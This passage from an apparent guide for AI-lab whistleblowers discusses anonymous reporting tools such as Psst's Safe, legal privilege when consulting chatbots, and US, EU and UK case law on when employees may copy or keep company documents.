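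The toolkit also contradicts itself. AIWI tells readers to photograph documents with "your personal, non-work phone", then tells them never to use "personal devices tied to your identity" for evidence. Nearly every personal phone is tied to its owner by a phone number and an account. AIWI acknowledges that a compromised phone or leftover metadata could link the photographs to the insider, but does not say which instruction to follow. It also suggests websites such as Smallpdf for removing metadata from PDFs, which could mean uploading a confidential document to another company. None of this affects the researcher, who has no documents to carry. Anyone who does want to photograph a document first needs to find out whether doing so is legal.

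### When the facts identify the source

No tool can stop a company from narrowing down who disclosed a fact that only a few people know. Three people were in the launch meeting, so if a newspaper quotes R.K. as saying "We'll do it after launch", the company has two obvious suspects besides R.K. One of them emailed the other about the launch that afternoon. The email would help the researcher in a retaliation case but make an anonymous disclosure much harder. The Freedom of the Press Foundation gives the same warning about grievances that only one employee has raised.

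OpenAI's custom ChatGPT for tracing leaks automates this kind of search. It compares the text of a news article with internal files and channels and shows who had access to the ones that match, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The account comes from one person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method doesn't require breaking encryption. But access to a file doesn't prove that someone leaked it, so the tool could also cast suspicion on people who told nobody.

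### The Psst Safe

One way to make the facts less revealing is for several people to report them together. Psst designed its Safe for this purpose. It is an information escrow, a store that keeps a report sealed until a set condition is met. The process has five steps:

1. The visitor confirms that they are not on a work device or network and that their own device has no employer software.
2. They describe their concern and can tag it with the organisation, the department and the type of concern.
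3. They choose whether to send the deposit to Psst's lawyers immediately, keep it sealed until another deposit matches, or store it privately with a date stamp. They can change their minds later, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025).
4. For deposits awaiting a match, Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. If two sets match, a lawyer decrypts the deposits to check and then contacts each person separately.
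5. Neither person learns who the other is or what they wrote unless they agree to share it.

Depositors have to trust Psst during the fourth step. When the Safe launched in January 2025, TIME reported that a lawyer has access to the decryption key, so an opponent could sue Psst to try to obtain it. The Safe is also slightly more open to attack than Signal because it runs in a browser, and users have to trust the server that delivers the page.

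Matches are rare so far. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told GIJN for *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that 55 employees used the Safe in its first year and that it had produced at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. GIJN reported that the private storage option was not yet working, although Psst's page offers it. It is worth asking Psst whether the option works before relying on it for a dated record.

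Psst loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto, a system that matches reports of sexual assault that identify the same perpetrator. A skipped safety test has no such identifier, so two colleagues could report it under different types of concern, and the lawyers might not see that the reports match. A more precise tag would help, but in a team of five it could also reveal who wrote it.

### Proving employment without giving a name

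Psst also needs to know that an anonymous depositor works at the company. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on this in 2025, and Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes three prototypes. The first checks that the person is connecting from the company's network, while making the connection look like traffic to an ordinary website. In the second, the employee sends a computer-generated grocery list from their work email to a personal address. The company's mail server automatically signs the message, which shows that the sender has an account there. The third produces a cryptographic proof that LinkedIn or GitHub has already verified the employee's work email address, without revealing the employee's name.

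The first two methods use the employer's own network or email, which Psst tells insiders to avoid on its entry page. The LinkedIn method doesn't, and it also works for former employees who verified their address before leaving. All three show at most that someone is connected with the company, so a member of the lab's security team could pass the check and make a decoy deposit. Under Psst's current process, that person would learn little, because depositors can't see each other's information.

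The Harvard lab also built a prototype that would stop anyone from opening a report early. The insider's device encrypts the report for its eventual recipient, then splits it into fragments and sends them to independent servers. Each server releases its fragment only when enough reports share the same company and issue tags. If rebuilding a report took any three of five fragments, someone who broke into two servers still couldn't read it. Psst's lawyers currently match reports by hand, but it plans to automate the matching.

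### If no lawyer reads the deposit

Psst tells depositors that by choosing to be contacted, now or after a match, they confirm that they want legal advice, which keeps their information privileged. It doesn't promise this for private storage. TIME's broader statement that privilege protects information in the Safe is therefore doubtful for privately stored deposits. Someone who stores an account for their own later use has not asked a lawyer for anything, so the company could probably demand it in discovery, as it could a diary.

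Someone waiting for a match has a stronger claim to privilege, because they wrote to lawyers to get advice. But the advice depends on a match that may never happen, and a lawyer may never open the message. No court appears to have ruled on this situation. Anyone who needs to be sure of privilege should ask to speak to a lawyer immediately.

Psst's lawyers make contact only when there is a match, according to AIWI's *Psst*, so nobody acts on an unmatched report. Meanwhile, the company can release the model, and legal deadlines keep running. For example, an employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. A sealed deposit is also probably not a protected disclosure, since it hasn't reached any of the recipients listed in the California statutes. Waiting for a match may suit someone with a vague, long-running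 worry, but not the researcher, whose company is about to launch.

### Asking a chatbot

A lab employee may be tempted to consult a chatbot before a lawyer, but their employer may run the chatbot. Judges disagree about how far the law protects such conversations, even when another company runs the service.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about defence strategy, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations to third parties, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The conversations did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. He also waived privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into Claude. Rakoff left open whether the answer might differ if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use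 Claude.

*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes four civil rulings from 2026 that instead upheld work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. In one of them, *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), the court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented litigant's prompts. Several of these courts reasoned that people lose the protection only if they disclose material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. The *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes this test in the Michigan case.

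That test could work against lab employees. If an OpenAI employee asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI broke the law, OpenAI runs the chatbot and is also the likely adversary. The employee could argue that privacy rules keep consumer conversations away from the company's lawyers and security staff, but Lee and colleagues describe no ruling on such a case. Using a work account is even riskier. After the Texas ruling, the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins suggested that employers may want to monitor employees' interactions with AI.

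An OpenAI researcher who instead describes the skipped test to Claude gives OpenAI's confidential information to Anthropic, a competitor. *The Inherent Risks of AI* (2025), written by the law firm Outten & Golden for prospective whistleblowers, warns that such a disclosure may breach a confidentiality agreement and advises against putting confidential information into any AI tool.

An AI agent can also receive files that nobody has typed in or uploaded. On 2 December 2026 a Kansas judge ruled that a litigant had violated a protective order by giving a Codex workspace access to Airbnb's confidential files without the required safeguards. The litigant had argued that the files never left his own drive (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The ruling interpreted that order's AI clause and didn't decide privilege. Even so, an insider who lets an agent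 search the folder holding their notes should expect an opponent to argue that this counts as submitting the notes to the AI.

Outten & Golden accept using chatbots to get basic legal background and to find a lawyer. This is reasonable if the researcher uses a personal account with a company unrelated to the employer and leaves out any facts about the case. On the employer's own chatbot, even asking for a whistleblower lawyer could reveal what the researcher is trying to keep private.

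## When may an insider copy or keep company documents?

The safety researcher can consult a lawyer without taking anything from the company, but could also copy the minutes and the evaluation tracker from the team's launch folder in seconds. US law gives employees no general right to copy company documents. A law that protects someone who reports wrongdoing doesn't automatically protect them when they take documents to prove it, and courts decide case by case whether the taking was reasonable. Lawyers call this self-help discovery, because the employee gathers evidence without waiting for the court process that would make the company hand it over.

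Keeping documents can cause as much trouble as copying them. Employment contracts often require departing staff to return everything confidential, so an engineer who lawfully saved a report at home may breach their contract by keeping it after they leave.

### The six factors

The best-known test comes from the Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008). Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster who worked from home, had joined a class action that accused her employer of paying women less. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She found none about pay, but sent them claim files, some containing policyholders' personal information, to jog her memory of times when her supervisor had retaliated against her. The lawyers passed the files to the company in discovery, and the company fired her. The appeals court ruled for the company after weighing six factors:

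1. How the employee obtained the documents.
2. Whom the employee gave them to.
3. What they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to the employee's claim.
4. Why the employee handed them over, and whether this was in response to a discovery request.
5. How far the employer's privacy policy reached.
6. Whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

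Niswander had proper access to the files and gave them only to her lawyers, but the court thought these points helped her only slightly. She had searched the files for evidence instead of finding it by accident, and she could have written notes about the incidents.

The judges disagreed about the sixth factor. Judge McKeague thought that an employee who can preserve evidence without breaking company policy must do so. Judge Gilman, who wrote the main opinion, would not rule out protecting an employee who took confidential documents to a lawyer for advice, even if the employee had another option. They didn't need to settle the point to decide the case.

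*Niswander* was a discrimination case, and the Sixth Circuit doesn't cover California, so the six factors are a guide for most lab employees rather than a binding rule. The Tech Worker Handbook reprints a version of them from Kohn's 2017 book, but the third question in that version covers only how confidential the documents were. Readers who rely on it could overlook whether the documents are relevant to the employee's claim, which often decides these cases.

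### Rulings for and against employees

Employees who take documents in bulk tend to lose in court. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, enforced a confidentiality agreement against an employee who had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of data after looking only at the file names. The court did not decide whether it would protect someone who took less, but said they would have to show that taking the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue their claim. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia, applying California law, refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents merely because the documents might help them blow the whistle.

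Taking only a few pages isn't always safe either. The Sixth Circuit discussed the case of O'Day, an employee who searched his supervisor's desk after missing a promotion, copied a list ranking colleagues for layoff and showed it to one of them. O'Day lost, and so did an employee named Watkins, even though Watkins said he had found salary profiles in a book left in the open and had shown them only to his lawyer.

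Some other employees have done better. In *Kempcke v. Monsanto* (1998), a manager found documents on his company computer that seemed to reveal a plan to push out older managers, gave them to his lawyer, and refused to return them. The Eighth Circuit let his retaliation claim proceed because he had found the documents innocently and had not misused them. In *Vannoy v. Celanese*, an employee lost his job after giving company documents to the US Internal Revenue Service. He had engaged in protected activity and later won his retaliation claim, according to *When Taking Health Information Is Protected Activity*. The same article describes another employee, Aldrich, who said she took emails to save evidence for a colleague's case. She lost, partly because she had no claim of her own and never gave the emails to the colleague's lawyer.

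### Erhart v. BofI

The case of Charles Matthew Erhart is probably the most useful for a lab employee in California. Erhart was an internal auditor at BofI, a bank in San Diego, and had signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 he reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators, lost his job and sued. The bank countersued within days. The Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2017) went through his actions one at a time:

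| What Erhart did | How the judge ruled |
|---|---|
| Gave information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the bank's main regulator | Protected, on his account of the facts; the bank could not enforce the agreement against these reports |
| Emailed files to his personal Gmail, printed others, and downloaded more to his own computer and a USB drive | A jury should decide whether he reasonably needed them to support his allegations |
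| Emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, and opened files on his girlfriend's computer | A jury could find this protected; for the email, it would have to find that he was saving relevant evidence from a risk of destruction that he reasonably perceived |
| Allegedly gave confidential information to *The New York Times* | Not protected if it happened, which Erhart disputed |
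| Put bank information in his public court complaint | A jury should decide whether his claim reasonably required it |

Erhart told the court that every document was related to a specific allegation and that he had properly opened each one while doing his job. The judge noted that many of the files seemed relevant.

At trial in 2022, the jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims, including breach of contract, computer misuse and conversion (wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property). It awarded Erhart $1.5 million, according to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023). The court added $2.4 million for his legal fees, as reported in Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023). The bank lost its appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case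 that October, according to Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025).

Erhart's victory took ten years, and the bank also sued his mother and his former girlfriend. An insider who asks a relative to look after a file may expose that relative to a lawsuit. The case also has limited value as precedent, because the verdict binds no other jury, the Ninth Circuit marked its decision as non-precedential, and the appeal concerned retaliation, defamation and damages, not the copying.

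### Immunity for trade secrets

Congress created a narrower but firmer protection in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an individual who discloses a trade secret has immunity from federal and state trade secret law if three conditions hold:

1. The individual discloses it in confidence. A private meeting with a lawyer qualifies, but a post on a public forum doesn't.
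2. The recipient is a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official. Journalists and friends are not on the list, and neither are foreign regulators.
3. The individual's sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who also wants the documents for a book or a new job doesn't qualify.

Separate provisions allow people to put trade secrets in court papers filed under seal and to use them in a retaliation lawsuit, subject to similar limits. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer can still sue a worker it failed to notify, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the Act.

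The first reported ruling on the immunity, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), went against the employee. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, removed boxes of documents and a laptop after company lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation. He returned the laptop but not the documents, which he said he had given to his own lawyer to assess whether Unum was breaking the law. Unum sued, and the judge refused to dismiss the case because it was unclear what Loftus had taken and whether he had any other use for it. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court and destroy their copies.

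In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, the law professor Peter Menell argues that this ruling defeated the immunity's purpose, which was to spare whistleblowers the cost of defending a lawsuit. He thinks the employer should have to produce concrete evidence of an improper disclosure once the employee swears there was none. Menell's reading fits the word "immunity" better than the judge's, but an insider can't assume other judges will adopt it.

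The immunity did protect Wendy Christian in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018). She had kept company documents after her dismissal and then sued for discrimination. Her lawyers turned over more than 22,000 pages in discovery, and the company countersued. According to *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the trade secret claim because Christian had given the documents to her lawyers under a court's discovery order. But she had taken them before the Act existed, so the ruling does not establish that an insider may copy documents on that scale today.

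Christian also had an existing lawsuit, from which the judge could see why her lawyers needed the documents. Loftus had not filed a lawsuit before his employer sued, so the judge had to start from the employer's account of events.

### What the immunity leaves out

For AI insiders, the largest gap is still lawful dangers, which fall outside the third condition.

The immunity also doesn't cover leaks to the press. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) reports that UL, a product-testing company, fired an employee named Callington who had given confidential documents to *The New York Times*. UL then sued him for trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and conversion. Whistleblower statutes rarely protect such leaks either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect leaks to the media,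 and the judge in Erhart's case applied the same reasoning to the other statutes Erhart relied on, including Labor Code 1102.5.

Even a disclosure to a lawyer leaves other claims open, because the immunity applies only to trade secret law and only to the disclosure. Troutman's *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (2019), written for employers, explains how a company can sue over the way an employee acquired the material instead:

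- A company can sue for breach of contract if the employee signed a confidentiality agreement. Courts disagree about when public policy overrides such agreements, although an SEC rule bars companies from using them to obstruct reports to the SEC.
- A conversion claim targets the taking or keeping of the documents themselves. The judge in *Unum* thought this claim would probably succeed, whereas Niswander defeated a similar one even though she lost her case over the dismissal.
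- Computer misuse claims depend heavily on access. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), such a claim survived against an employee who had taken a laptop and forwarded confidential files to her personal email.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal computer misuse law, so employees generally don't violate it by misusing files they are entitled to open. California's Penal Code 502 is broader and can apply to someone who is allowed to open a file but copies it without permission.

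Criminal prosecution for trade secret theft is less likely. The main offence carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Someone who gives one report to a lawyer for advice doesn't have that intent.

### Europe and the UK

EU law gives insiders more protection. Under Article 21 of the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, people who make a protected report are not liable for acquiring or accessing the information unless doing so was itself a crime. The Directive's preamble gives the example of an employee who has lawful access to documents and copies or removes them in breach of contract. A researcher in a lab's Dublin office could therefore be protected after copying a report, while a colleague in San Francisco who copied the same report would be exposed to a contract claim. Hacking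 into an account would still be a crime. The Directive covers only certain breaches of EU law, which now include breaches of the AI Act.

UK law protects an employee's disclosure but not the methods used to gather evidence for it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), the Court of Appeal ruled against a teacher who had broken into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure.

### One report or a whole drive

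Suppose two researchers at a US lab learn that the company plans to breach its published safety framework by releasing a model despite an alarming cybersecurity evaluation. One keeps a copy of the evaluation report for her lawyer, while the other downloads the team's entire shared drive, including the model's code.

| Factor | The single report | The whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| How she obtained it | It comes from her own project, and she uses it for work | She downloaded it in bulk and has never opened most of the files |
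| Who received it | Her lawyer | Her lawyer, who now also holds the model's code |
| What it contains | Confidential results that bear directly on her concern | Some of the company's most valuable secrets, nearly all irrelevant |
| Why she took it | To get advice on a specific suspected violation | In case something useful turned up |
| Company policy | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it |
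| Other ways to preserve the evidence | Notes and a list of documents might have been enough | The same, and she had no need at all for most of the files |

The first researcher has a reasonable argument under the six factors and under the "reasonably necessary" test from *Cafasso*. If her lawyer is the only recipient, she can probably also claim trade secret immunity. But she could still lose her job or face a contract claim, especially if the judge agrees with McKeague about the sixth factor. Her position also depends on what is in the report, because one that lists pass rates needs less secrecy than one that includes a working attack.

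The second researcher would probably lose, even though her download includes the same report. She would struggle to show that she took the model's code solely to investigate the release decision, and the company would have good reason to treat her as a thief.

### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell shows how differently the two sides can describe the same files. Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Sources inside Google, quoted in the Handbook, told *Wired* that after Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work Gmail account about incidents she thought were discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021, saying she had triggered an internal security system.

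Google fired her in February. It said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents".

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a script that collects personal notes could also collect business documents. Because Mitchell's notes were in a company account, she had to take them from Google's systems before she could use them elsewhere. Someone who writes factual notes at home doesn't have this problem. Using a script also makes it harder to argue that someone chose each document for its relevance.

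### Lists instead of copies

The advice from the Handbook's lawyers fits the case law well. One of them, Mary Inman, says that employees can access documents that are part of their job but shouldn't go on "fishing expeditions", and should take only what is relevant to their case. One of her clients got into trouble for downloading an entire database. Another faced criminal charges after stealing a boss's password to get damaging information.

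Inman is particularly wary of documents the company could claim are protected by its attorney-client privilege, such as a memo from its lawyers about whether a release is legal. She tells insiders not to give these to their lawyer or to investigators, who might have to withdraw from the case after reading them. She advises insiders to tell their lawyer that such documents exist instead, so that a separate lawyer can screen them.

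The safest alternative to copying documents is to list them. Kohn recommends that employees, while still at the company, compile a detailed list of materials to subpoena. An entry might read, "Evaluation tracker, cybersecurity tab, in the team's launch folder; L.M. maintains it." A lawyer or investigator can use this to demand the right file without the employee having removed anything. Some document titles are also confidential, so the list should go only to the employee's lawyer.

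Some older tips on the same Handbook page, taken from a 2019 book, conflict with this advice. They are meant to make it harder for a company to work out who collected a document, but leaving fewer traces doesn't reduce anyone's liability. If the company later finds out what happened, the concealment will make the copying look less innocent under the first factor. Some of the tips could also throw suspicion on colleagues who did nothing.

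### When evidence might disappear

The best argument for copying is that a list is useless if the company destroys the documents before anyone demands them. The judge in Erhart's case took this seriously, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which shredded two tons of documents just before the SEC began investigating Enron. The judge also quoted legal scholars who argue that documents help the SEC decide which tips deserve attention. The SEC received more than 3,200 tips through its whistleblower programme in 2013.

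An AI insider may also have reason to doubt that a subpoena will come, because if the danger is lawful, there may be no agency with the power to investigate it and no lawsuit in which to demand records.

Courts have been more sympathetic to employees who had specific reasons to fear that documents would be destroyed. A general distrust of management would be much less persuasive. In *Deltek v. Department of Labor* (2016), the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling for a woman who had emailed relevant documents to her home account because she reasonably feared that colleagues would shred them. Erhart said that the bank had told auditors not to put suspected violations in writing and was breaking into the locked cabinets at his desk.

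A lawyer can sometimes protect evidence that the insider hasn't copied by sending the company a letter demanding that it preserve the documents on the insider's list. If the company then destroys them, a judge can penalise it. But the letter warns the company that someone is preparing a claim, so an insider who wants to remain anonymous may not be able to use it.

The duty to preserve evidence applies to any copies an insider already has, so they should consult their lawyer before returning or forwarding them. Deleting files from a work computer is especially damaging, because someone who claims to be preserving evidence can't easily explain why they destroyed some of it. BofI accused Erhart of erasing hundreds of files from his work laptop, and the employee in *1-800 Remodel* deleted files from her work computer.
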